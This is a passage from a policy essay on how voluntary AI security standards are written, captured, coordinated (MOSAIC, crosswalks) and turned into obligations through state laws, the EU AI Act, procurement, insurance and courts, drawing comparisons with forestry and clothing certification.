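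Developers are also not the only experts. Outside security researchers know how attackers work, and cloud companies know how to protect data centres. Mueller and Yoo add that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and companies that build applications have different interests, so one may expose another's self-serving claim. They are less likely to do so when they all want to avoid the same cost.

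In the steel-conduit case, expert review did not prevent capture. A professional panel had approved the plastic product, but people who mostly attended just to vote defeated it.

### Which safeguards would work?

Separate voting groups are the most direct answer to a packed meeting. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders instead of across the whole membership. In their example, civil society makes up 15% of a body's participants, and the body could declare consensus even if most of them objected, as long as almost everyone else agreed. Separate groups would prevent this. With such groups in 1980, the steel companies' recruits would have changed the result only in the manufacturers' group. Similarly, new timber companies that join the FSC cannot enlarge their chamber's share of the vote.

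Someone still has to decide who belongs in which group. A consultant may represent a technology company without saying so, and JTC 21 does not require consultants to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. FINRA faces a similar complaint about public board members with long careers in the securities industry. Requiring every group's consent gives developers a veto. If they use it to block a strict standard, they can carry on as before and the people at risk remain unprotected.

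Funding helps groups that cannot afford to attend. The EU legally recognises one organisation each for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, and pays them to take part in European standards work. One of them, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), publishes the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to help others follow the work, and a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness reviews the newsletter. But the four organisations have no votes and no automatic right to attend ISO and IEC meetings, where many of the drafts begin. One non-profit's expert waited nine months for access to documents. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also finds that small companies and many delegations from poorer countries lack time and money.

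Public comment is cheaper and leaves a record of objections, which makes capture easier to detect. It has little effect on the agenda, because the drafters have usually settled the main questions before the public sees a draft. Companies can also use the process more than anyone else. Mueller and Yoo cite a study of the US Environmental Protection Agency in which industry groups had 170 times as many informal communications with the agency as public interest groups did. A standards body could reduce the imbalance by answering each substantial objection in writing, no matter how many people made it.

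A government or foundation could address the problem earlier by paying independent engineers to write the first draft. Companies would then have to argue for changes instead of defending their own text. Britain did something similar when it wrote the code that became ETSI's AI security standard, and NIST's Zero Drafts project also supplies early text. The drafters would still need information from developers and a funder without a stake in the result. Wei and colleagues note that companies already help pay for some technical staff in government.

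Antitrust law can punish capture after the fact. *Allied Tube* gives companies a good reason not to pack a vote against a competitor, and standards bodies a reason to adopt better rules. But the Supreme Court ruled eight years after the vote, and Indian Head could sue because it had lost sales. If every developer agreed to a weak rule on protecting model weights, there might be no excluded competitor to bring a case. The people harmed by a stolen model would find it much harder to show that the rule had restrained trade.

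## Do rival standards converge, and in which direction?

Companies that cannot capture a strict standards body can support a weaker one instead, as most large American forest companies did with SFI. The two bodies' standards may then converge, or grow more alike. The weaker body might tighten its rules to win over buyers, or the stricter one might relax its rules to win over producers. The two standards might also come to cover the same subjects in the same words but require different things.

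*Minding their own business?* (Fransen 2010), a study of labour standards for clothing factories, sets out the arguments for a race to the bottom and a race to the top. Some managers prefer cheap rules, so a standards body that needs members may relax its own, and its rivals may have to follow. But other companies expect strict rules to reach everyone eventually and would rather get used to them early. The people who write the standards also meet at the same conferences and may come to agree on good practice. Research has not settled the matter. Grabs, Auld and Cashore observe that scholars of private governance draw widely different conclusions from the same evidence.

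### Three ways to be strict

Some of the disagreement comes from how strictness is measured. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) found that scholars often meant different things by a "strict" standard. It distinguishes scope, prescriptiveness and performance level.

Two forest standards that both cover logging beside streams have the same scope on that issue. If one only requires owners to make a plan, while the other bans logging within a fixed distance of the water, the second is more prescriptive. If both ban logging, one within 10 metres of the water and the other within 30, they differ only in performance level.

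Judge-Lord and colleagues compared FSC's American standard with SFI on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How many issues does the standard address? | Little change in either |
| Prescriptiveness | How firmly does it require something definite? | Both rose, FSC's by more |
| Performance level | How demanding is the requirement? | No overall score; FSC asked for more on wages and indigenous rights, SFI on several matters useful to business |

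Most of the changes came in 2010, when at least one of the standards changed on 27 issues. On 18 of these, prescriptiveness rose and the gap between the standards widened, usually because FSC added requirements where it was already more prescriptive. They converged upwards on only one issue, the continual improvement of logging operations, where FSC was catching up with SFI. On two others, land tenure and benefits to local communities, FSC moved closer to SFI by dropping requirements. In 2015 SFI narrowed the gap on chemicals, plantations and tribal land.

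The forestry standards FSC and SFI converged little, though they did not race to the bottom either. FSC's new rules were more likely to cost companies money, while SFI was often more prescriptive about things that companies might do anyway or that helped the industry's image, such as training workers and educating the public. A standard written by AI developers could similarly add many firm requirements on staff training and record-keeping but leave the expensive protections optional.

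The international standards of FSC and PEFC followed a different pattern. Both became more prescriptive, PEFC's slightly faster, and they came to cover similar issues, though FSC's remained much more prescriptive about ecology. So even among forest labels, whether standards converge, and in which direction, depends on the pair compared.

### Improvement under public comparison

Standards bodies sometimes revise their rules after comparing themselves with their peers. Fransen (2015), in *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance*, cites a 2010 study by Overdevest on this process and notes that it can bring rivals closer together or keep them apart. For example, a campaign group might show a retailer that only one of two labels requires outside audits. If the retailer then asks the other scheme about it, that scheme might add audits to keep the retailer's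 support. SFI's move from self-reporting to outside audits would fit this pattern.

Such improvement is compatible with the findings of Judge-Lord and colleagues, who studied a later period. The industry schemes had large, obvious gaps in the 1990s, and a buyer could easily see whether a label had outside auditors. By 2008 the remaining differences were in detailed rules on streams or old trees, which few buyers would read. Public comparison may therefore be better at making standards cover the same subjects than at making them equally demanding.

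### When does a weaker rival do good?

A weaker standard can increase total protection without converging with a stricter one if it attracts companies that would otherwise follow no standard. In a hypothetical market of 100 companies, 40 follow a strict standard and each prevents 10 units of harm, for a total of 400. A new standard is then introduced that prevents only 4 units per company. If 30 companies that had followed no standard adopt it, they prevent another 120 units. But if 20 companies also switch to it from the strict standard, each prevents 6 fewer units, and the loss of 120 units cancels the gain.

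More generally, let *N* be the number of newcomers, *D* the number of defectors, and *s* and *w* the harm each company prevents under the strict and weak standards, respectively. Total protection changes by *Nw* − *D*(*s* − *w*). With the values above, the weak standard increases total protection only if there are more than 1.5 newcomers for every defector.

Upward convergence improves this result. If the weak standard rose from 4 units to 7 and kept all its adopters, the newcomers would add 210 units and the defectors would subtract only 60. However, some newcomers might leave because of the extra expense, and nobody yet has good enough measurements of the harm an AI security standard prevents to do this calculation.

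### Why clothing standards stayed apart

Clothing companies and their suppliers had good reasons to want a common standard. A factory that sews for several brands may face several labour codes and inspections, whose requirements can conflict. Yet Fransen's *Why do private governance organizations not converge?* (2011) found almost no convergence in the industry. Fransen reports that the number of organisations with different approaches had risen from five to seven since scholars first wrote about the prospect of convergence, and that the organisations had no general agreement to share audits or accept one another's inspections.

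The most serious attempt at convergence began in 2004, when five of these organisations and the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist network, started a joint project. After almost a year they agreed on a common labour standard that included a living wage, but only for use in research in Turkish factories. Some did not commit to keeping it afterwards, including the Fair Labor Association, whose own code did not require a living wage.

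Some participants hoped the research would show which way of checking factories worked best. Such a finding would have forced the organisations to admit that some methods were worse than others. A representative of one organisation told Fransen that the trials were "not meant to be a beauty contest", and by the end of 2006 the organisations had dropped the comparison.

Another agreement that year did change the rules. The Business Social Compliance Initiative, a retailers' scheme that campaigners and unions had refused to join, wanted the backing of Social Accountability International, whose board included both groups. In return, the retailers made the living wage a requirement in their code, where it had been an aspiration. The written standards converged upward, but companies kept control of the inspections. A global union and a labour rights group left Social Accountability International's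 board after the deal.

Fransen found the same combination across the industry. More companies adopted codes based on the conventions of the International Labour Organization, but they also relied more on inspections that businesses controlled. A comparison like that of Judge-Lord and colleagues would have recorded only the stricter written rules, because it leaves out auditing and enforcement. Two AI standards could likewise both require outsiders to attack a model, while only one lets the developer choose the attackers.

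Fransen begins by explaining that some of the organisations existed because their supporters had rejected an earlier one. The Worker Rights Consortium's supporters thought companies had too much control over the Fair Labor Association, and student activists attacked the association with a website that imitated its own. A merger would have required one side to give up its reason for starting a separate body.

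Each organisation had also invested in staff, routines and members. By 2004 they knew what they wanted and could work out what they would give up in each compromise. Fransen therefore doubts that rivals become easier to reconcile as they get to know one another, and suggests that agreement may be easier in a field's early years, before positions become fixed. If that is right, AI standards bodies have a better chance of converging now than they will in ten years.

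The dispute was also ideological. Labour standards limit companies' power over workers, so unions cared as much about who carried out inspections as about how well the inspections worked. Better technical evidence could not settle the dispute. AI standards bodies can probably agree on the format of an agent's credentials more easily than on who decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

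Fransen and Conzelmann (2015) compared four industries to find out why some have many private regulators and others only one. Forestry and clothing were fragmented, while electronics and chemicals were cohesive. They link fragmentation to a combination of conditions, including having many small companies and involving civil society in governance. By that reasoning, the few frontier developers could settle on one standard fairly easily, while the many companies that build agents would find it harder. But a single standard may be a sign that the industry wrote it without its critics, so it isn't necessarily strict.

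### How AI standards are growing more alike

Rival standards can converge through merger, mutual recognition, crosswalks or overlapping membership. Merger goes furthest because it leaves one text, as happened in sustainability reporting and HTML. The main AI security standards have not merged. Instead, consortia have absorbed work that companies began on their own. Google published its Secure AI Framework in 2023, and *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024) presented CoSAI as a forum that would build on it. Cisco later donated CodeGuard, a project for securing code that AI writes, to CoSAI (CoSAI, 2026). Such donations reduce the number of competing texts and let the donor supply the first draft.

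Under mutual recognition, each body keeps its own standard but accepts the other's checks. The Fair Labor Association and the Fair Wear Foundation did this on a small scale in clothing. The American company Liz Claiborne belonged to the Fair Labor Association, its subsidiary Mexx joined the Fair Wear Foundation, and the two organisations agreed to recognise each other's work on them. Mutual recognition is mostly unavailable in AI for now because few of the bodies check companies, so most have no results to exchange. Accreditors do recognise one another, but this only helps an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gain acceptance in other countries and doesn't make it count towards a rival standard.

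Overlapping membership is much more common. OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and the AI Alliance have all joined CoSAI. By its own account, OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free guide to AI security, shaped both ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act. The guide's founder, Rob van der Veer, co-edits the European draft.

Different standards list similar threats partly because they share authors. Agreement among independent groups would be good evidence that the lists were complete, but the same few people advising every group could have left the same gap in each list.

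### What a crosswalk can match

A crosswalk links standards without merging or changing them. The OWASP Gen AI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, published on 1 September 2026, connects 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST and ISO frameworks and the EU's AI Act. A security team worried about hidden instructions in documents could look up that risk and find the relevant parts of the frameworks it already uses. It could then reuse its records and see which risks it had missed.

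A link in a crosswalk shows that a framework addresses a risk, but doesn't by itself show how much the framework requires. For example, if a crosswalk linked CoSAI's paper on identity, which describes a payment agent, with ISO/IEC 42001 under the heading "human approval of irreversible payments", the link would show that both documents address such approval, but not how strict either one is about it.

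| Question | CoSAI's paper | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| How does the text reach the subject? | It names human approval of irreversible actions | It requires the company to assess and treat its AI risks |
| Must a person approve payments? | No, approval is a recommendation | Only if the company decides that its risks call for it |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The company, though the paper advises human oversight where agents handle money | The company, by its own criteria |
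| Can an outsider certify the result? | No | Yes, for the management system |

The link would be correct, since both standards concern the same danger. But a company that requires approval for every payment above €500 and one that lets its agent send €1 million unsupervised could both conform to both standards. A buyer who saw only the link might assume that either standard guaranteed human approval.

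Similar terms can also make forest standards look equivalent when they are not. FSC protects "High Conservation Value Forests" and SFI protects "Forests of Exceptional Conservation Value", but Judge-Lord and colleagues found SFI's rules much less prescriptive. Fischer, Aguilar and colleagues (2005) note in *Forest Certification* that some forest standards require particular practices or results, while others let each owner design a management system, so even a careful table has to compare different kinds of rules. ISO/IEC 42001 and a list of technical controls differ in the same way.

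A more useful crosswalk would record whether each clause is a requirement or a recommendation, what threshold it sets and who checks compliance. Many of the threshold entries would be blank, which would be useful for buyers to know.

### MOSAIC

The broadest attempt to coordinate AI security standards is MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The OWASP AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, organised the invitation-only meeting near Washington on 21 April 2026 where the founders agreed to start it. The other founders were NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and a second OWASP group, the GenAI Security Project. Neither ISO/IEC nor ETSI was a founder, though MOSAIC's members hope to align their work with ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee.

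SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes the problem as ten respected bodies offering ten definitions of "AI risk". MOSAIC's founders planned to agree on common meanings for safety, security and risk, and to share their plans to spot duplication early. Each would describe its work on a standard "initiative card". They also chose the identity of AI agents as their first joint topic, with NIST as convenor. Members stay independent and do not have to change their standards.

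The results so far are modest. At the launch, the AI Exchange introduced a shared taxonomy that links terms and controls across the participating standards, and a test version is online. The public repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, had no releases in June. The people at the meeting had made only personal commitments, so MOSAIC's *Roadmap* set 1 August as the target for a charter that the organisations would approve. It is unclear whether they met it.

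In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) said the project would at worst produce a map of the initiatives and a short list of issues, such as terminology, on which a few of them would try to agree. At best, it would become a busy platform that helped many organisations speak with "one voice". He also asked the board to approve the project quickly, because he did not want other organisations to set up alternatives first.

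That worry has a precedent in coffee and cocoa, where so many sustainability labels competed that several groups tried to coordinate them. Fransen found that the coordinators became rivals too. The labels had their own alliance, ISEAL, which protected its members' independence. Food brands thought ISEAL was too slow and supported a Dutch programme instead. A representative of that programme wanted to put the labels in a room, "lock the door, and not let them out until they agree". Large retailers created a third programme to score labels against a common benchmark. ISEAL declined the retailers' programme's first offer to cooperate because ISEAL's members disliked being ranked.

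Standards bodies run MOSAIC themselves, as they do ISEAL. That makes joining easy, but no member has much reason to tell another that its standard is weak or redundant. Large buyers of AI could apply more pressure, for example by refusing to answer more than one security questionnaire, but they might also start a rival programme to suit themselves.

MOSAIC has not stopped its members or anyone else from writing new standards. The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE in August. The OWASP GenAI Security Project released the Agent Control Standard on the same day it published its crosswalk. Both may fill gaps, but they give MOSAIC more to coordinate.

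### Alike in scope, not yet in performance

AI security standards have so far converged mostly in scope and vocabulary. They increasingly cover the same threats, and a company can trace one threat through many of them. CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance also agree on some practices for agents, such as checking permissions throughout a session instead of only at login. The standards show much less sign of converging on performance levels, partly because many set none.

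Adopting common terms is a normal early stage of convergence. It is useful because two committees that define "security" differently may argue for months without noticing that they agree. But common terms can also make weak standards look equal to strong ones, especially to buyers who rely on a crosswalk without reading the clauses it maps.

Agent identity will be a better test of MOSAIC than its definitions. CoSAI and the Cloud Security Alliance both belong to MOSAIC, but their designs differ. If NIST can get them to accept the same credentials, agents built to either design could work together. The two bodies would still have to decide how large a payment an agent may make without a person's approval.

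## How do voluntary standards become requirements?

Lawmakers more often refer to standards that somebody else has written than set detailed rules themselves, such as a limit on how much an agent may pay without a person's approval. A weak reference only requires a company to explain which standards it uses, while a strong one requires regulators to presume that a company following the standard has obeyed the law. Buyers, insurers and courts can also make a standard hard to refuse without new legislation.

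Peter Cihon made an early case for governing AI through standards in a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon argued that international standards could spread safe practices among developers across countries, partly because world trade rules press governments to base their regulations on such standards. But Cihon warned that the standards then in preparation might do little for safety in basic AI research.

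### Explaining which standards a company uses

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, refers to standards in the weakest way. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, it applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. *SB 53* requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

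The clause names no standard and sets no minimum. The Governor of California (2025) summarised it as a duty to describe how the company "has incorporated" standards, which implies that it has incorporated some. The statute requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" incorporating them, so one that used very few could arguably comply by saying so. But that statement would be public, and customers and journalists could compare it with those of rival developers.

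The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same clause but requires the description to be "in detail". It can also turn a developer's explanation into an obligation, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

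Suppose a developer's framework promises that two employees will approve every copy of a model's weights, a rule it took from a voluntary standard. No law required that rule, but once the developer has published it, letting one employee copy the weights alone could cost the developer $1 million. This gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible. For example, a developer might say only that it "considers international standards where appropriate", a promise that is hard to break because it is so vague.

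The frameworks began as a voluntary practice. New York's legislators wrote that the major developers had already established them "as an industry best practice", but that not every developer was giving the public consistent and sufficient information. Lawfare describes SB 53 as formalising what a few developers, such as Anthropic, were already doing. The practice therefore became law because leading companies had adopted it, and the law is probably less of a burden on them than on a developer that had published nothing.

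MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share nearly identical definitions, as the basis for a national standard. OpenAI called this "reverse federalism". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) sees a de facto national standard emerging from the state laws, though only for transparency.

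A statute that copies current practice can soon fall behind it. A California agency must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law is hard to update. The group wants a federal law that lets agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. New York has taken a small step in this direction. It gave rule-making power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

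### A defence for companies that follow a standard

A law can also protect companies that follow a standard. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. It offers a defence to a company that "substantially complies" with either the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, which accompanies the AI Risk Management Framework, or another recognised framework.

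Lawyers disagree about how much this defence covers. Greenberg Traurig says it protects any company that substantially complies with the NIST framework or a similar one. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says it protects a company only from liability for violations that the company discovers itself. The grammar favours the narrower reading, because the NIST clause appears in a list of ways a defendant "discovers a violation", alongside feedback and testing. Following the framework seems to matter only when the company discovers the violation through an internal review.

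If a company follows the NIST profile closely but first learns of a violation from the attorney general, the defence would protect it on the broad reading but perhaps not on the narrow one. Even without the defence, the company could avoid a lawsuit by correcting the problem within 60 days and documenting what it had done. The defence therefore matters most to a company that cannot correct a violation in time. If a court finds the violation incurable, the law sets penalties of $80,000 to $200,000.

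Colorado has repealed a similar clause in its 2024 AI Act. The Act required companies to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could demonstrate this care through a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. LawFuel lists ISO/IEC 42001 as the other standard they could align their programmes with.

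Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) doesn't mention NIST, ISO or any risk framework. It focuses on telling people when AI has influenced a decision and letting them ask for a human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the requirement for a risk programme. Without that duty, companies had much less need for a defence based on NIST's framework, which shows that a standard can lose legal value even when its text hasn't changed.

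Ohio's data breach law has offered a broader defence since 2018. A company that victims sue for failing to protect their data can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a listed framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This defence applies in private lawsuits, whereas only the attorney general can sue under the Texas law.

### Compulsory audits without an agreed standard

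Unlike the California and New York laws, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires an outside audit every year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of the New York law also required outside audits, but the final version does not.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
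| Duty to publish a framework begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Developer must describe its approach to standards | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires that a developer's auditor have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

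These rules would prevent the crudest ways of buying a favourable verdict, but the developer still chooses its auditor and can hire a different one the next year.

The law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming a standard. The phrase comes from financial auditing, where accountants have agreed for decades on how to check a company's books. AnIntent reports that NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, told Illinois legislators that no recognised auditing standards or certified auditors existed for frontier models. NetChoice often opposes state technology laws, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty. ISO/IEC 42006 does not fill the gap, because it covers audits against ISO/IEC 42001, which is not what the Illinois auditor will be checking.

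The auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section of the law on frameworks, mostly by checking whether the developer wrote a framework covering the required subjects and followed it. The auditor can inspect access records if the framework says that only 20 named employees may copy a model's weights, but has little to test if it promises "appropriate" protection. The law also doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the developer's limits on catastrophic risk are strict enough. Developers could fill part of this gap by copying requirements from precise technical standards into their frameworks, but the law doesn't require them to.

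Auditors will have to describe their methods in their reports, so outsiders could compare one auditor's work with another's. A common method might develop that way before any standards body agrees on one.

The Illinois law also lets developers make some federal guidance binding on themselves. The state must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least roughly equivalent to its own rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow one of them instead, and it violates Illinois law if it doesn't. A voluntary NIST guideline could therefore, in principle, become enforceable against a developer that chose it. But an eligible document must require independent audits, which voluntary guidance rarely does. A standard from ISO or CoSAI would not qualify unless a federal document adopted it. New York has a similar option, but only for reporting incidents.

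### Presumption of conformity in the EU

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, AI systems that follow a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements that the standard covers. The European committee JTC 21 drafts the standard, and national bodies approve it. The European Commission then lists the standard if it decides that the text meets the needs of the law, and the presumption begins only with that listing.

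A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance in another way, but doing so is expensive. Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and the law requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". The company that follows a listed standard can show a regulator that it ran the prescribed tests, and the regulator then has to find a reason to doubt the result. The other company has to persuade the regulator that its own tests were good enough. The difference is even greater for some biometric systems, because a provider that applies harmonised standards in full may assess its own compliance, while one that doesn't must pay an outside body to do it.

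The presumption has had little practical effect so far. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEPA reports that CEN and CENELEC published the first in July 2026, about fifteen months late. It covers how providers of high-risk AI organise and document their quality controls, and it still needed the Commission's recognition. CEPA expects many companies to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as well, because the two standards overlap but serve different purposes. The certificate helps companies deal with customers around the world, while the European standard will help only with the EU AI Act.

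The EU has delayed its requirements for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave the missing standards as a main reason. A company that opposes a law could therefore benefit from slowing down the private committee that writes the standards for it.

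If the standards bodies deliver no standards, or inadequate ones, Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which bring the same presumption of conformity. That possibility gives the committee a reason to finish, but the Commission would need the same scarce experts to write the specifications.

### The EU code of practice

Article 40 also covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, but no harmonised standard for them was ready when their providers' duties began in August 2025. The EU used a code of practice instead. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published".

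Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others. They took about nine months, from the autumn of 2024 to the publication of the final text on 10 July 2025. JTC 21 took more than three years to publish its first standard for the AI Act. The experts were faster partly because they decided on the wording themselves after hearing objections, without needing a vote of national delegations. The Commission and the member states then judged the code adequate.

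The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to write a safety framework, assess severe risks before release, protect the model weights and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

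Signing the code does not bring the full presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while other developers may get more requests for information about their methods. It can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Its power to fine developers of these models began on 2 August 2026, so companies had signed a year before they could be fined for breaking the underlying rules. That is fairly good evidence that they valued legal certainty, but weaker evidence that they deferred to the code, since they had to comply with the Act in some way anyway.

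The code could also gain legal effect outside Europe. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly proposed to treat developers as compliant with one of the bill's main duties if they agreed to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, the article on codes of practice. The equivalence clause in SB 315 covers only federal documents.

### Buyers, insurers and courts

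A large buyer can require a standard in its contracts. The US Defense Department did this with NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a list of controls for protecting sensitive information on contractors' computers. Since the end of 2017, the department's contracts have required many suppliers to apply it, and those suppliers must pass the requirement on to subcontractors who handle the same information, which can include small machine shops.

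At first most contractors assessed themselves, and many claimed to have done more than they had. In November 2025 the department began phasing in a programme that requires some of them to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract. The following month Congress told it to develop security requirements for AI suppliers and to build on existing programmes of this kind. Procurement clearly turned guidance into an obligation here, but moving from a contract clause to routine outside checks took about eight years. Having an assessor inspect a supplier's working systems also makes it harder for the supplier to buy a compliant product and use another, as agencies reportedly did under the OSI rule.

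Insurers can also push companies to follow a standard by refusing to cover those that don't, or by charging them more. American fire insurers helped fund the laboratory now called UL, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. Insurers with few records of past losses especially need such tests, because they cannot otherwise tell careful customers from careless ones.

AIUC-1 applies this idea to AI agents. After a company passes the audit and its agent withstands the test attacks, insurers use the results to decide whether to cover losses the agent causes, and at what price. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained such cover after AIUC-1 certification. Demand for separate cover may grow because insurers have, since January 2026, had standard wording they can add to ordinary liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. But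 ElevenLabs' policy shows only that insurers accepted the certificate once. Evidence that AIUC-1 had become a practical requirement would have to include many cases in which insurers refused to cover uncertified companies.

Insurance also gives companies a reason to tell the truth about their precautions. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after an attack. It alleged that the company had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that falsely claimed to follow an AI standard could likewise lose its coverage after an attack.

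Courts can give force to a voluntary standard after someone has been harmed. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a widely used standard is evidence of what reasonable companies do. If a bank's AI agent sent a customer's savings to a thief without human approval, the customer's lawyer could point out that CoSAI recommends such approval for irreversible actions. The bank would then have to explain why it hadn't required it, and a jury might not care much that CoSAI calls this only a recommendation.

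A company that follows a standard can still lose a lawsuit. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but an American appeals court still found the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By the same reasoning, a court could find that every AI developer had protected its model weights badly, even if all of them followed their industry's standard.

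The state AI laws do not block this route. New York's RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it does not limit their rights under other laws.

### What regulators look for, and what happens next

A regulator can enforce a standard only if an outsider can check whether a company has met it. "Protect model weights adequately" is too vague to check. "Require two people to approve every transfer of weights, and keep the records for five years" is easy to check, although it may not be the best protection. Mueller and Yoo note that lawyers usually use "standard" for something open-ended, such as reasonable care, and "rule" for something exact, such as a speed limit. The technical standards they recommend are closer to rules, because they are meant to turn broad principles into measures that people can verify.

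Regulators also care about how a body reached its decisions. Under US policy since the 1990s, federal agencies are supposed to prefer voluntary consensus standards to rules of their own where practical. The body behind such a standard is supposed to be open and balanced, handle objections fairly and allow appeals. CoSAI, which its sponsors control, would find this test harder to meet than ISO would. A fair process gives the regulator some protection if a company later challenges the rule in court. But that process takes time, and a standard that arrives after the law's deadline is of little use. The EU's experience suggests that a regulator may have to choose between waiting for a formal standard and using a less formal one that is ready in time.

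Once a law refers to a standard, the standard gains authority with regulators and courts because they begin to rely on it. The text also becomes harder to change. In the EU, a revised standard brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission has listed it, and companies that have already paid to follow the old version have a reason to resist the change. Attackers can therefore start using new ways to steal model weights before the standard is updated to address them.

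Texas avoids part of this delay by referring to the "most recent version" of NIST's profile, so if NIST publishes a better text, the Texas defence changes with it. The disadvantage is that NIST could weaken the profile, which would make the defence easier to claim without a vote in the Texas legislature.

Lobbying also tends to move from the legislature to the standards committee. A company that cannot get a requirement removed from the AI Act may still be able to get a weak test for it into the harmonised standard. JTC 21 argued at length over whether "risk" meant risk to people or to the organisation, and the argument was worth having only because the result would affect legal compliance. Steel producers packed the fire association's 1980 meeting for much the same reason.

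### Should private bodies have this much power?

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards by comparing them with real governments rather than an ideal regulator. An ideal regulator would be democratic, expert, quick and good at enforcement, but these virtues conflict. Consulting everyone takes time, and the people who understand a technology best often have a financial stake in it. Mueller and Yoo cite the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting an arrangement only because it falls short of an unachievable ideal.

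Mueller and Yoo also argue that competition tends to produce better standards than government choice does. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. They contrast this with the Clipper Chip, a US government scheme of the 1990s for encrypted communications that police could unlock. Few people used it, a researcher showed that it had serious flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years. They point out that a bad specification does much more damage when a government makes everyone use it.

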